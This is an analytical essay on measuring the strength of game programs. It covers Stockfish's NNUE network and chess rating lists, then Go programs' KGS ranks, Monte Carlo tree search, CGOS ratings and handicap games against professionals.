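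In DeepMind's 100-game match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Its 64 percent score corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points, with an error margin of about 33 either way. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) mentions that some people contested the conditions. Stockfish had a fixed minute for every move, so it could not save time for difficult positions, and only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so the volunteer testers could not repeat the match, and the program does not appear on any of their lists.

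Hand-written evaluation was still improving. In January 2020, Stockfish's developers announced that version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. On CCRL's 40/15 list, the difference is 103 points on four processors. If the match was fair, AlphaZero's lead was therefore equal to two or three years of Stockfish's ordinary progress.

AlphaZero's method entered the rating lists through Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero), an engine built by volunteers that anyone with a suitable graphics card can run. Lc0 won a TCEC season in 2019. By June 2020 CEGT had tested it with several successive networks, and Schüle listed the latest at 3514 in the 40/20 list, where Stockfish 11 on eight processors had 3515.

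### How NNUE updates its network

A large network would slow an alpha-beta search far too much. NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") avoids this by reusing most of the calculation from one position to the next. Programmers first used it for shogi (Japanese chess) and then adapted it to Stockfish. *Stockfish NNUE* describes the design.

The inputs of the first chess version are yes-or-no facts about where a king and one other piece stand, such as "White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3". There are about 41,000 possible inputs, given 64 king squares, ten kinds of other piece and 64 squares for that piece. At most 30 are true at once for each king, because the board holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

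Each input has its own column of 256 numbers, set during training. To evaluate a position from scratch, the engine adds up the columns of the true inputs, once for White's king and once for Black's. The two sums, of 256 numbers each, are called the accumulator.

Now suppose that a white knight on f3 captures a pawn on e5. For each king, the engine

1. subtracts the column for the knight on f3,
2. subtracts the column for the black pawn on e5, and
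3. adds the column for the knight on e5.

Adding or subtracting these three columns takes 768 operations per king, compared with 7,680 for adding up 30 columns again. A move without a capture changes only two columns. If the white king moves, all the inputs that refer to its square change, and the engine has to rebuild White's half of the accumulator. When the search takes a move back, the engine returns to the previous accumulator.

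The 512 numbers then pass through two small layers of 32 units each, which produce the score. These layers have about 17,000 weights, compared with some 10.5 million in the first part of the network, so the program can calculate them in full for every position. AVX2 instructions also let a processor add 16 numbers at once, and so a whole column in 16 steps.

Stockfish's developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions that an engine had searched to moderate depth, so it learned to approximate in one step what a search would find. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version searched at half the old speed, though it still examined more than 50 million positions per second. By the developers' rule of thumb, halving the speed lowers a version's strength by about 100 points in matches between versions. The network's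 evaluations were accurate enough to make up for this loss and gain about 90 points more.

### The step of 2020

Stockfish's developers added NNUE on 6 August 2020. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a gain of 93 points over the hand-written evaluation in 60,000 games at 10 seconds per side on one thread, and 89 points in 40,000 games at 20 seconds on eight threads. Later that month the developers made the engine a hybrid that used the network when material was fairly even and the hand-written evaluation otherwise. This made it up to 10 percent faster and added about 20 points.

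Stockfish 12 came out on 2 September. Shortly before the release, Jouni posted a test against Stockfish 11 in *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?*, with 20,008 wins, 2,129 losses and 27,725 draws, a lead of 130 points. Larry Kaufman got 120 points in a smaller match on release day, which he reported in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020). The rating lists gave smaller figures. The table draws on Kaufman's comparison of several lists in the discussion of Banks's *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (17th October 2020)*, on Schüle's reports for CEGT, and on Sandin's last Swedish list.

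| Test | Conditions | Gain of Stockfish 12 over 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish developers | Direct match | 130 |
| Kaufman | Direct match, 2 min + 1 s, one thread, low-draw openings | 120 |
| CCRL blitz | One processor | 110 |
| CEGT 40/4 | One processor | 108 |
| CEGT 40/20 | One processor | 95 |
| CEGT 25 min + 8 s | One processor, development version of 24 August | 75 |
| CCRL 40/15 | One processor | 44 |
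| CCRL 40/15 | Four processors | 35 |
| SSDF | 40 moves in two hours, eight cores | 18 |

The last two gains have wide error margins, about 31 points for CCRL and 43 for the SSDF. Taken alone, the SSDF result is consistent with either no gain or a gain of 60 points.

### Why the measurements disagree

The gain shrinks as the engines get more computation, partly because longer games produce more draws. In the four-processor test that Banks reported in November, Stockfish 12 lost only two of 512 games, so it could hardly improve its score except by turning draws into wins.

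Kaufman also considered the possibility of "very bad scaling", meaning that the network's real advantage shrank when both versions had more time. The developers' two tests do not support this. The second gave each side about 16 times as much processor time as the first. NNUE's lead in rating points stayed almost the same, but it won 5.9 game pairs for every pair it lost, up from 3.6. Apparently its advantage grew, and the rating lead did not grow with it because the share of draws rose from 45 to 61 percent. Even the second test used only about as much computing as a CCRL blitz game, so it cannot show what happens in a game of several hours.

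The choice of opponents seems to matter less. At blitz speed the two lists gave 110 and 108 points, not far below the 120 and 130 from direct matches. But the gap was only 66 points in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz. *Chess.com Computer Ratings* (2020) has Stockfish at 3730 and Stockfish Classic, which lacks the network, at 3664, based on only 649 and 399 games.

The openings also differed. Kaufman had picked a book meant to reduce draws, while Banks used books of ordinary openings for the slow CCRL games. Jouni called the Swedish list's December 2022 edition "more like book test" because of its separate books. The effect of the openings on the 2020 gain is unknown, because nobody seems to have repeated the slow tests with unbalanced positions.

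Rating software explains very little of the difference. Kaufman thought that without Bayeselo's compression the gain on CCRL's 40/15 list would still be only about 50 points. Elo's plain formula, applied to the four-processor scores of 76 percent for Stockfish 12 and 73 percent for Stockfish 11, gives a gain of 36 points instead of 35.

In September 2020 Schüle rated Stockfish 12 on one processor at 3544 in the 40/20 list, 29 points more than Stockfish 11 had on eight processors in June. On that list, the new neural network evaluation raised Stockfish's rating more than going from one processor to eight did.

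### Graphics cards beside processors

CCRL's adjustment of thinking time works only for engines that run on CPUs. Lc0 does most of its computation on a graphics card, and a CPU benchmark cannot measure how fast the card is. A fair match would need a rule for how many CPU cores equal one card.

Engines that search at very different speeds can be about equally strong. In an August 2020 tournament that a contributor posted in RogerC's *Stockfish 12 dominating CCRL* (2020), Lc0 on an Nvidia RTX 2060 card examined 4,300 positions per second with a large network and 90,000 with a smaller one. Stockfish with NNUE examined 1.4 million on one thread, and CFish, a version of Stockfish 11 with hand-written evaluation, reached 15 million on eight threads. After 1,000 games each, all the entrants were within 23 points of each other.

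Based on this tournament, one could equate an RTX 2060 with one fast processor thread running NNUE. Before August 2020, the same card would have equalled about eight threads. The equivalence therefore depends on the programs, and comparing the hardware by price or electricity use would give different results.

CCRL ranked Lc0 in the same list as engines that ran on ordinary processors, and included its graphics card in the entry. In early September, Stockfish 12 on one thread was rated 50 points above Lc0 on an RTX 2080. The two had never played each other, because the only tester with that card had not tested the new Stockfish. Their ratings were linked only through other opponents, many of them much weaker. Modern Times, one of CCRL's testers, warned that the gap might change once the two engines played each other.

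CEGT also lists Lc0 beside the other engines, even in its 25-minute list, where CPU engines may use only one core. In a 100-game match between the two leaders, Stockfish 12 beat Lc0 with 11 wins, 86 draws and 3 losses. That is a lead of 28 points, close to the 30-point gap in the 40/20 list. The main difficulty was testing time. A tester could run five games between CPU engines at once and finish 100 in about 28 hours, but a match with Lc0 ran one game at a time and occupied the computer for most of a week. Lc0 therefore entered the 25-minute list with only 200 games and an error margin of 44 points, while Stockfish 11 had 700 games and a margin of 19.

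The SSDF ran Lc0 on a single graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 3060 Ti, and named the card in the entry. Lc0 took first place with 3591 points in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022). A year later a newer version became the first program on the SSDF list to pass 3600, though further games lowered its rating below that mark. The card came out in 2020, while Lc0's opponents ran on a processor from 2017. When Sandin posted the last list, a reader asked for newer hardware and estimated that a more recent Ryzen would be about four times as fast. In Strangmüller's test, Stockfish 13 gained 20 points from one doubling of threads, so a faster processor could easily have reversed Lc0's final lead of four points.

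TCEC uses two separate servers, so the organisers' choice of machines determines how much computing power each kind of engine gets relative to the other. Pohl used one notebook for both kinds. In *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing*, he ran Stockfish on 14 processor threads and Lc0 on the built-in RTX 3060. The test shows which engine is better on that notebook, and the result might differ with another graphics card.

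### Other engines adopt NNUE

For a short time, Stockfish had an unusually large lead over other CPU engines. On CCRL's blitz list in September 2020, Stockfish was 215 points ahead of Komodo 14 on one thread. Komodo's developers released Dragon, their own NNUE engine, that November. In the Swedish list of December 2022, Sandin rated Dragon's first version at 3542 and Komodo 14 at 3461, a gain of 81 points on the same hardware. Stockfish 12 was only 19 points above Stockfish 11 in the same list. Komodo had been further from the top, where draws compress rating gaps most, so the network had more room to raise its rating.

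Smaller projects also adopted neural networks. Igel 2.8.0, one of the first other engines to use NNUE, gained 68 points over its previous version on CEGT's 40/20 list in October 2020. Booot 7, for which Alex Morozov wrote his own network code, was 42 points above its predecessor with a hand-written evaluation on the Swedish list. Rebel 16.2, which also uses a neural network, had 3547 points on that list at the end of 2023, the same as Stockfish 12. By November 2025, according to *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (13th December)* (2025), four different engines at the top of the Fischer Random list were within 36 points of each other, although gaps on that list are unusually wide.

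In 2024, Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation formula and added a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to judge. Stockfish's networks now learn from larger ones, and the developers used more than 100 billion positions of Lc0's evaluation data for Stockfish 18, the first release of 2026. They also gave the network "threat inputs", which directly encode which pieces are under attack. According to the notes for PlentyChess 8.0.0 in *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026), that engine introduced threat inputs. Reckless also adopted them.

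Stockfish 19 dropped the second network again and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Versions 18 and 19 each gained at most about half as much as the first NNUE network. Lc0 lost the TCEC final in 2025, and Reckless, which runs on ordinary processors, replaced it in the early 2026 final. Stockfish won that final with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* (2026).

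### A break or a step within the trend

The case for a break rests mainly on Stockfish's own development. Hundreds of changes between versions 10 and 11 gained 50 points in total, while the single change of 6 August 2020 gained about 90. Erdil and colleagues found a "salient" jump in Stockfish's efficiency in 2020 and attributed it to neural networks. A model with a steady trend and small random fluctuations could not reproduce the jump, so they used a family of models that allows sudden jumps. By their conversion, a gain of 93 points means Stockfish needed about half as much computing as before. At their estimated rate of 55 percent a year, that is a year and a half of progress.

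The rating lists that use slow time controls show no unusual gain in 2020, when Stockfish 12 introduced NNUE. On the last Swedish list, version 12 gained 18 points over its predecessor, less than version 11 (27 points) or version 13 (22 points). On CCRL's 40/15 list with four processors, version 12 gained 35 points, while versions 8 and 9 had each gained just over 50. But these engines almost never lose, so the lists could hardly have shown a 100-point jump between them and are weak evidence that none took place.

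Stockfish improved unevenly between 2016 and 2021, although its developers described progress as steady when they released Stockfish 14 in 2021. That version was at least 400 points ahead of Stockfish 7, a top engine of 2016, which is an average gain of about 80 points a year. Almost a third of the 400 points came between versions 11 and 12, in less than eight months.

CEGT's lists contain better evidence for continuity, because part of Stockfish 12's gain over Stockfish 11 came before the network. On the 40/4 list, a development version of 30 May 2020, more than two months before the developers added NNUE, was already rated 3526, about 40 points above Stockfish 11. Stockfish 12 reached 3594, so the network and the other changes of that summer account for about 68 of the 108 points it gained.

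In June 2020, Lc0 led CEGT's 25-minute list with 3506 points, 58 ahead of Stockfish 11. The NNUE version of Stockfish reached 3524 that autumn, which was a gain of 75 points for Stockfish but raised the leading rating by only 18. A graph of the best engine running on a CPU therefore jumps in 2020, while a graph of the best engine on any hardware barely moves. The earlier points on the second graph depend on which graphics card CEGT's testers owned.

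## Go program ranks on the KGS server

The KGS server ranked Go programs and people with the same calculation. Operators logged their programs on under ordinary accounts, and the programs played mostly people. Their ranks therefore needed no separate calibration, whereas the compilers of chess lists set the overall level of their ratings from a few hundred games against people or by fixing the rating of one engine. The best Go program's rank on KGS rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 8 dan in 2016.

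### How KGS calculates a rank

KGS's *Rating System Math* gives the probability that player A beats player B in an even game as

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (rank of B − rank of A)))

The formula treats ranks as continuous numbers, so a player in the middle of 4 dan has a rank of 4.5. The constant k sets how much a one-rank difference changes the predicted odds of winning. This is Elo's formula in different units, with one rank equal to 400k / ln 10 rating points. For a handicap game, KGS subtracts one from White's rank for each stone and also adjusts for komi, the points that White normally gets for moving second.

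KGS varies k with the strength of the players. In the forum discussion *KGS ranking system*, the contributor yoyoma gave an example that implies a k of about 1.3 for 4-dan players. A player in the middle of 4 dan (4.5) takes White against a player at the bottom of 3 dan (3.0). Because they are one rank apart, White gives up komi, worth half a stone, which reduces the gap from 1.5 to 1.0. White's chance of winning is then 1 / (1 + e^(−1.3)), or 79 percent. At this k, one rank equals about 226 Elo points.

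Like Bayeselo, KGS looks for the ranks that make the actual results most probable. It calculates one player's rank at a time and then repeats the process, because each new rank affects the opponents' ranks. As with Ordo, a player with no wins or no losses has no finite best rank, so the server shows a provisional one with a question mark.

Unlike the chess lists, KGS has to allow for players who improve. It counts only ranked games from the last 180 days, played on the full 19×19 board with at most six handicap stones. Older games have less weight, as do games against opponents whose own rank is uncertain. A contributor to *Oddities in KGS ranking system* calculated that, for someone who plays steadily, the last month supplies about 40 percent of the rank and the last three months about 80 percent. Those shares fit a weight that halves every 45 days. The weighted average age of the games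 is then 53 days, so a steadily improving program's rank reflects its strength nearly two months earlier, unless its operator opens a new account.

In the same discussion the server's author, who posts as wms, explained how he tuned the system. A test program calculated ranks from all games except the last month's, predicted the last month's games, and added up the logarithms of the probabilities it had given to the actual winners. For example, a system that gives two winners 80 and 40 percent scores ln 0.8 + ln 0.4 = −1.14, better than the −1.20 of a system that gives them 50 and 60 percent. Handicap games had a separate score. A version that assumed each player improved steadily predicted no better, so wms dropped it.

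The formula uses only differences between ranks, so KGS also needs an anchor. According to KGS's *Anchors*, the server assigns fixed ranks to a group of regular, stable players. After every calculation, it shifts all ranks by the same amount so that the group's average computed rank equals its average assigned rank. When KGS published the anchors' names, those players played fewer rated games, and only on their best days, so the list is now secret.

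### Programs without ranks

David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, warned Grace that data from before programs played on KGS is poor (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). Before then, programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

The scattered match results imply very different playing strengths. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes a series of matches, sponsored by the Ing Foundation of Taiwan, between the yearly champion program and trainee professionals of about amateur 6-dan strength. When the series ended after 2001, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more, which suggests a level of about 6 kyu, eleven ranks below 6 dan. But in 1994 the program Go Intellect lost all three of its games against young players despite a 15-stone handicap, which suggests a level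 below 10 kyu if those opponents were also about 6 dan. In 1998 very strong players could still win after giving programs 25 to 30 stones, and in 2003 Go++ needed nine stones to beat a 5-kyu amateur, which suggests about 14 kyu.

Converting stones into ranks is doubtful at such handicaps, since KGS warns that the effect of more than a few stones is probably not linear. A bigger problem is that people who knew a program's weaknesses could give it far more stones than people who did not.

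Games between programs could show their order of strength but not their human ranks. UCSF, a university in San Francisco, hosted a web page for a computer Go ladder, on which a new program challenged the one on the lowest rung and climbed until it lost. Go websites usually put the best programs at 5 to 10 kyu, but pookpooi (2016) pointed out in *Zen gets 8 dan on KGS* that this figure had been out of date since 2006. GNU Go, a free program that won the first numbered KGS tournament for programs in April 2005, belongs to the generation that the figure describes.

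### Monte Carlo tree search

Chess engines evaluate the position at the end of each line they search, but nobody had found a good formula for evaluating Go positions. In September 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a method that does without one, now called Monte Carlo tree search. A French team was developing a closely related method for its program MoGo. The program stores the positions it has examined as a branching tree and repeats four steps many thousands of times:

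1. From the current position, follow moves already in the tree, each time taking the move with the highest value of w/n + c × √(ln N / n).
2. Add one new position to the tree.
3. Play the game to the end from there with quick, largely random moves.
4. Record the winner at every position along the way.

Here n is the number of trial games that have gone through a move, w is the number of those it won, N is the number that have gone through the position before it, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 0.5 and that 1,000 trial games have gone through a position, where one move has won 330 out of 600 and another 20 out of 40. Their values are 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60 and 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71, so the program tries the second move next, although it has won a smaller share of its games. If the second move keeps losing, its value drops and the search returns to the first.

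A faster computer plays more trial games and so gets better estimates. According to the British Go Association, the best earlier programs had hardly benefited from faster processors.

The method looks for the move that wins most often, whatever the margin, so programs play strangely when the game is lopsided. Ingo Althöfer, a contributor to *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, explained that Many Faces often started playing desperate moves once its estimated winning rate fell to 40 percent, and resigned at 30. High handicaps are also difficult, because a program that gives six stones begins far behind, loses nearly all its trial games, and can hardly tell a good move from a bad one. To get around this, some programmers credited White with imaginary points that shrank during the game, but they had to tune the number of points for each handicap.

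### From 1 dan to 8 dan

Zen, by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima, reached most of the milestones on KGS. In *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, yoyoma (2010) reported that Zen was the first program to hold 1 dan and 2 dan, and had now held 3 dan for at least 20 games. The later ranks come from reports made at the time by yoyoma, in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* and *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), and by pookpooi. In the table, "15 seconds a move" means that a player could exceed 15 seconds only about nine or ten times in the game.

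| Date | Program (account) | Rank | Hardware | Thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2006 | GNU Go and its rivals | 5 to 10 kyu, the usual estimate | — | — |
| 2008 | MoGo | 2 to 3 dan, one professional's estimate | Supercomputer, 800 nodes | — |
| 2009 | Zen | 1 dan | — | — |
| August 2010 | Many Faces of Go | 1 dan | — | 10 seconds a move |
| August 2010 | Zen (Zen19) | 3 dan | — | About 15 seconds a move |
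| June 2011 | Crazy Stone (bonobot) | 5 dan for a few days, then 4 dan | — | 15 seconds a move |
| June 2011 | Zen (Zen19D) | 5 dan | 26 cores in six PCs | 15 seconds a move |
| January 2012 | Zen (Zen19S) | 5 dan | 26 cores in four PCs by March | 20 minutes, then 30 seconds a move |
| March 2012 | Zen (Zen19D) | 6 dan | 26 cores in four PCs | 15 seconds a move |
| January 2016 | Zen (Zen19X) | 7 dan | 24 cores in one server | — |
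| June 2016 | Crazy Stone (CrazyPhone) | 6 dan | A mobile phone | 15 seconds a move |
| June 2016 | Zen (Zen19A) | 8 dan | 12 cores | 15 seconds a move |

MoGo's entry of 2 or 3 dan is an estimate by a professional who had lost to the program in a nine-stone handicap game, not a server rank. If Zen was the first program to hold 1 dan on KGS, MoGo had never held 2 or 3 dan there.

A blog post by Chris Ball gives lower ranks for Zen, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Leitl (2012) forwarded the post to a mailing list that February in *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*. Ball was probably following a KGS account that played slower games, since Zen19S had reached 5 dan only in January.

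Two days after announcing Zen19D's 6 dan rank, yoyoma reported that the program had won 36 of 58 rated games at that rank, or 62 percent. If its opponents were its equals after the handicap, the formula puts Zen ln(36/22) / 1.3 = 0.38 of a rank above them, with an error margin of about 0.4. But the server's handicaps fall half a stone short on average, because White gives up only the komi for a difference of one rank. A program that always plays weaker people should therefore win about 66 percent of its games at its correct rank. Either way, Zen had 6 dan strength at this speed.

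Zen19X reached 7 dan on 28 January 2016, a day after the news of AlphaGo, but this rank looked less well supported at first. Another contributor to the thread noted that nearly all its games had been moderate handicap games against low-dan players, with only one even game against a 7 dan. Three days later it had also beaten two players at each of the ranks 6, 7 and 8 dan, though Zen gave no komi in at least one of those games.

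In June 2016, five months after DeepMind published AlphaGo's method, Zen19A was ranked 8 dan on KGS. yoyoma noted in pookpooi's thread that the program resigned at once whenever the handicap was five stones or more, and that such short games did not count. Its rank therefore excluded the games that Monte Carlo programs play worst. In even or nearly even games, it may have been stronger than 8 dan. It won four of its first five games against kingmaker, a 9 dan, without komi, which is worth about half a stone. If it had been one rank weaker than kingmaker, it would have done that well with this advantage about one time in 20.

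Hardware explains little of the rise. The 26 cores Zen used in March 2012 had only about a fifth more total clock cycles than the cores it used in June 2011, and it later reached 8 dan on fewer than half as many cores. By then Crazy Stone, running on a phone, held the rank that Zen had needed a cluster to hold in 2012. Forum members expected programs to keep improving at the same pace. In a March 2012 poll, 22 of 27 voters thought a program would hold 7 dan within two years, but it took almost four.

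### Fast games and prepared opponents

Most of these ranks come from very fast games, and people benefit more than programs from extra time. The American Go E-Journal reported that Zen's two accounts in early 2012, Zen19S and Zen19D, ran on the same hardware, but the slow account held 5 dan and the fast one 6 dan. Thinking time alone was therefore worth about one rank. In 2011, a contributor to *Computers reach 5d on KGS* listed Zen19D at 5 dan and the slower Zen19N at 3 dan, but Zen19N also had a weaker machine and had last played in April. Althöfer estimated that Many Faces lost about half a rank in slower games.

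An outside opinion fits Zen's slow-game rank better than its fast-game rank. In March 2012, after Zen had won handicap games against a professional, the 9-dan professional O Meien said that it might be as strong as a strong Japanese 6-dan amateur (Nihon Ki-in, 2012). The British Go Association describes KGS ranks as rather stronger than Japanese ranks of the same number, so this probably means 5 dan on KGS.

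Opponents on a server also seldom study a program before they play it. In the 2010 discussion, John Fairbairn, who had worked on a computer for shogi (Japanese chess), recalled owning a chess computer that gave him a good game until he found its quirks. In Go terms, he wrote, it then fell from 1 dan to 6 kyu. He expected Zen's rank to fall far and fast in the same way once people could buy it and practise against it. Zen's rank rose instead, but this hardly refutes him, because the programmers kept releasing stronger versions and nobody left one version on the server for years to see whether people would learn to beat it.

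The closest thing to a test against a serious opponent is the matches with John Tromp, a computer scientist of about 1 dan. In 1997 he bet 1,000 dollars that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. At the end of 2010 he beat Many Faces 4 to 0. The program was also about 1 dan, and half a rank weaker in slow games, so the formula gives him almost a one in five chance of a clean sweep without any special preparation. In January 2012 he lost to Zen 3 to 1. He should win about one game in 180 against a program four ranks stronger, and about one in 14 against a program two ranks stronger. Zen's cluster had been too expensive for the rules of the original bet. If Zen ran on a smaller machine in 2012, Tromp's single win is not very surprising.

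### One account, several machines

An entry in a chess list represents one engine version on one kind of computer, whereas the operator of a KGS account can change both the program and the hardware behind it. Zen19D ran on six PCs in June 2011 and on four faster ones in March 2012, and *Deep Zen vs. Three Japanese Pros in 9X9* describes a different combination of processors later that year. The software changed as well, so a graph of the account's rank does not separate hardware improvements from software improvements.

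The KGS scale also shifted, because its anchors are human players and every rank on the server moves when some of them improve, stop playing or are replaced. kyulearner tracked several such shifts in *KGS Ranking adjustment?*. Ranks rose by about half a stone in August 2018 and fell by about a sixth of a stone at the end of September. Adjustments between the start of 2019 and mid-January 2020 raised them by a full rank in total. Paul Barchilon, the server's manager, replied that the ranks had long lacked suitable anchors and that he was gradually bringing them closer to American Go Association ranks.

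All of these shifts came after Zen reached 8 dan, so they do not affect the table. Because of them, though, a program ranked 6 dan in 2020 may have been no stronger than one ranked 5 dan in 2018. A long-standing KGS user recalled earlier, unintended jumps that the administrators reversed by replacing anchors. If any earlier shifts were as large as the later ones, they could move a date in the table by several months, but they could not produce a rise of seven ranks.

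### Tournaments between programs

KGS hosted tournaments for programs, usually monthly, from 2005 to 2017. The list on computer-go.info shows that Monte Carlo programs quickly took over. Crazy Stone won on the small 9×9 board in January 2006, and MoGo won a tournament of slow games on the full board that December. Zen was the yearly champion from 2011 to 2017, according to *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*.

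A tournament shows only which of the entrants did best, and the fields were often small. GNU Go won both full-board sections in September 2007, against three and five opponents, nine months after MoGo's success. In the autumn of 2016, when Zen was ranked 8 dan on the server, AyaMC won four tournaments in a row with two to four entrants each. The results do add some detail that whole ranks omit. Crazy Stone won every KGS tournament from December 2012 to March 2013, and Zen won the next six, so the two programs were probably close in strength that winter.

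### CGOS and its missing middle

CGOS, a server on which Go programs play each other automatically, resembles the chess lists more closely than KGS does. It uses Elo ratings and sets GNU Go at 1800. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the highest rating over time. On the full board, this rating rose slowly from 2006 to 2012 and was much higher in 2016, when programs had begun to use deep neural networks. The server was down between 2012 and 2015, so the jump includes any progress programs made in those years, when Zen stayed at 6 dan on KGS. The time limit had also changed from 20 minutes to 15 when the server returned.

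CGOS ratings also drifted much further than KGS ranks are known to have drifted. In January 2021 Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, reconnected a version that used the same neural network and hardware as one from 2018. Yamashita (2021) reported in *CGOS source on github* that the old entry was rated 4065 and the new one 3618. A difference of almost 450 points would be two whole ranks on KGS. Yamashita then gave both versions the same name so that they would act as a linking program. Their joint rating was 3778, but the other old programs' ratings hardly changed, and Coulom concluded that this had fixed nothing.

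He suspected that the cause was the loss of the older Monte Carlo programs. They had easily beaten GNU Go and easily lost to the programs with neural networks, so the two large rating gaps added up. Without them, a new program's rating depended more directly on its games against GNU Go and did not rise as high. Yamashita had seen something similar among human shogi players. Ichiyo Shimizu, the strongest woman in his calculation, was rated 1578 from all her games but only 1286 without her games against other women.

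Openings also distort the ratings. David Wu, who wrote the program KataGo, described a complicated corner sequence that some pairs of programs play in perhaps 30 percent of their games. One of the two regularly misplays it, so its opponent gains rating points from a single weakness. Wu suggested starting games from positions about 20 moves into professional games, with each program playing both colours, much as chess testers already do.

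## Handicap games against Go professionals, and AlphaGo

Besides earning ranks on KGS, Go programs played handicap games against professionals. Nick Wedd, who maintains the website computer-go.info, collected such games from 1986 to 2017, including the programs' losses, and used them to graph playing strength.

### From stones to a rank

Wedd explains his conversion in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. He assumes that the usual one stone per amateur rank holds at every level. A professional 1 dan counts as an amateur 6⅓ dan, and each further professional rank adds a third of a stone, which makes a professional 9 dan an amateur 9 dan. A handicap of n stones is worth n − ½. If a professional of p dan gives n stones, the game is therefore even for a program of rank

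6 + p/3 − (n − ½)

where 1 dan is 1, 1 kyu is 0, 2 kyu is −1 and so on.

Wedd's example is the Ing Foundation match of November 1997, in which Handtalk, then the leading program, played three trainees who each gave it 11 stones. He treats the trainees as amateur 6 dan and so puts the even point, the rank at which the game would be even, at 6 kyu. With the half stone it would be between 5 and 6 kyu, but his example ignores this. Handtalk won two of the three games. The graph shows each win as a translucent black ribbon covering everything below 7 kyu, one rank under the even point, and the loss as a white ribbon covering everything above 5 kyu, with Handtalk's likely strength in the gap between them.

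The gap is narrower than the evidence justifies. Under the KGS formula with a constant of 1.3, a program one rank below the even point wins 21 percent of games, and a program two ranks below wins 7 percent. Wedd calls the strengths under the ribbons only slightly improbable.

Opponents who knew a program's weaknesses could greatly distort estimates of its strength. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5 kyu, gave Handtalk 17 stones and won. By the same rules, that handicap would make an even game against a program between 21 and 22 kyu, about 16 ranks lower than the trainees' games suggest. Gailly may have played a weaker commercial version, but Wedd thinks it mattered more that he had spent many games learning to exploit its weaknesses. The graph leaves out games with handicaps of 18 stones or more, including Gailly's 20-stone win over Go++ that year. Monte Carlo programs are harder to exploit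 because their play is partly random, so the same trap may not work twice.

### From nine stones to three

The table shows how the handicap changed from 2008, when Monte Carlo programs first beat professionals on the full board. The last column is calculated with Wedd's rules and rounded to the nearest half rank.

| Date | Professional | Program and hardware | Stones | Winner | Even for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
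| March 2008 | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | MoGo, 256 cores for part of the game | 9 | Taranu | 2 kyu |
| August 2008 | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | MoGo, 3,200 cores | 9 | MoGo | 1 kyu |
| September 2008 | Kim | MoGo, 800 cores | 7 | Kim, twice | 2 dan |
| December 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Crazy Stone, 8 cores | 7 | Crazy Stone | 1 dan |
| February 2009 | Chun-Hsun Chou, 9 dan | MoGo, 640 cores | 7 | Chou 3, MoGo 1 | 2.5 dan |
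| July 2010 | Taranu | MoGoTW, 512 cores | 7 | MoGoTW | 1 dan |
| August 2011 | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | Zen, 26 cores | 5 | Zen | 3.5 dan |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | Zen, 22 cores | 5 | Zen | 4.5 dan |
| March 2012 | Takemiya | Zen, 22 cores | 4 | Zen | 5.5 dan |
| March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 4 | Crazy Stone | 5.5 dan |
| March 2013 | Ishida | Zen | 4 | Ishida | 5.5 dan |
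| March 2015 | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 3 | Cho | 6.5 dan |
| November 2015 | Lian Xiao, 7 dan | DolBaram | 4, 5, then 6 | Lian, Lian, DolBaram | 5, 4 and 3 dan |
| March 2016 | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | Zen | 3 | Zen | 6.5 dan |
| March 2016 | Kobayashi | DarkForest | 3 | Kobayashi | 6.5 dan |

The wins attracted the attention, but taken alone they overstate the programs' strength. Between September 2008 and February 2009, MoGo played seven games against Kim and Chou with a seven-stone handicap, including one that is not in the table, and won only the one in February 2009. At an average even point of 2.4 dan, one win in seven implies a strength of 2.4 − ln 6 / 1.3, or about 1 dan, whereas the win alone seems to show 2.5 dan. In one of the losses, MoGo chased a group of stones across the board in a ladder, a forced sequence of captures that fails if the defender has an extra escape.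 Kim had one, and MoGo kept chasing from move 39 to move 73. Few human players of 1 dan would do that, so an average rank is a poor description of how the program played.

Zen played enough four-stone games against professionals to show a trend, winning less often after 2012. computer-go.info lists 14 such games from March 2012 to February 2016, excluding a 2013 event where it is unclear which programs played. Zen won seven of them, at an average even point of a little under 5 dan. It won five of six games in 2012, one of seven from 2013 to 2015, and the only game in early 2016. If Zen's chances had stayed the same, a split as uneven as the one between the first two periods would occur about one time in 40. The true figure is somewhat higher because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the results.

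Zen's KGS rank stayed at 6 dan from 2013 to 2015, and its programmers had presumably not made it weaker, so its opponents had probably become better at playing it, or more careful. Three of its six losses in those years were to two Taiwanese professionals, Chun-Hsun Chou and Ping-Chiang Chou, who played programs at conferences year after year.

The British Go Association doubts how seriously the professionals took these exhibition games. It reports that Takemiya lost by 11 points giving five stones and then by 20 giving four, even though the smaller handicap should have helped him. The margins may mean little, since Monte Carlo programs don't optimize for them and a professional who is losing may take risks. After Zen beat Atsushi Ida with four stones in February 2016, a British 4 dan in yoyoma's 6-dan thread found the program's play dull and thought the handicap had been too large.

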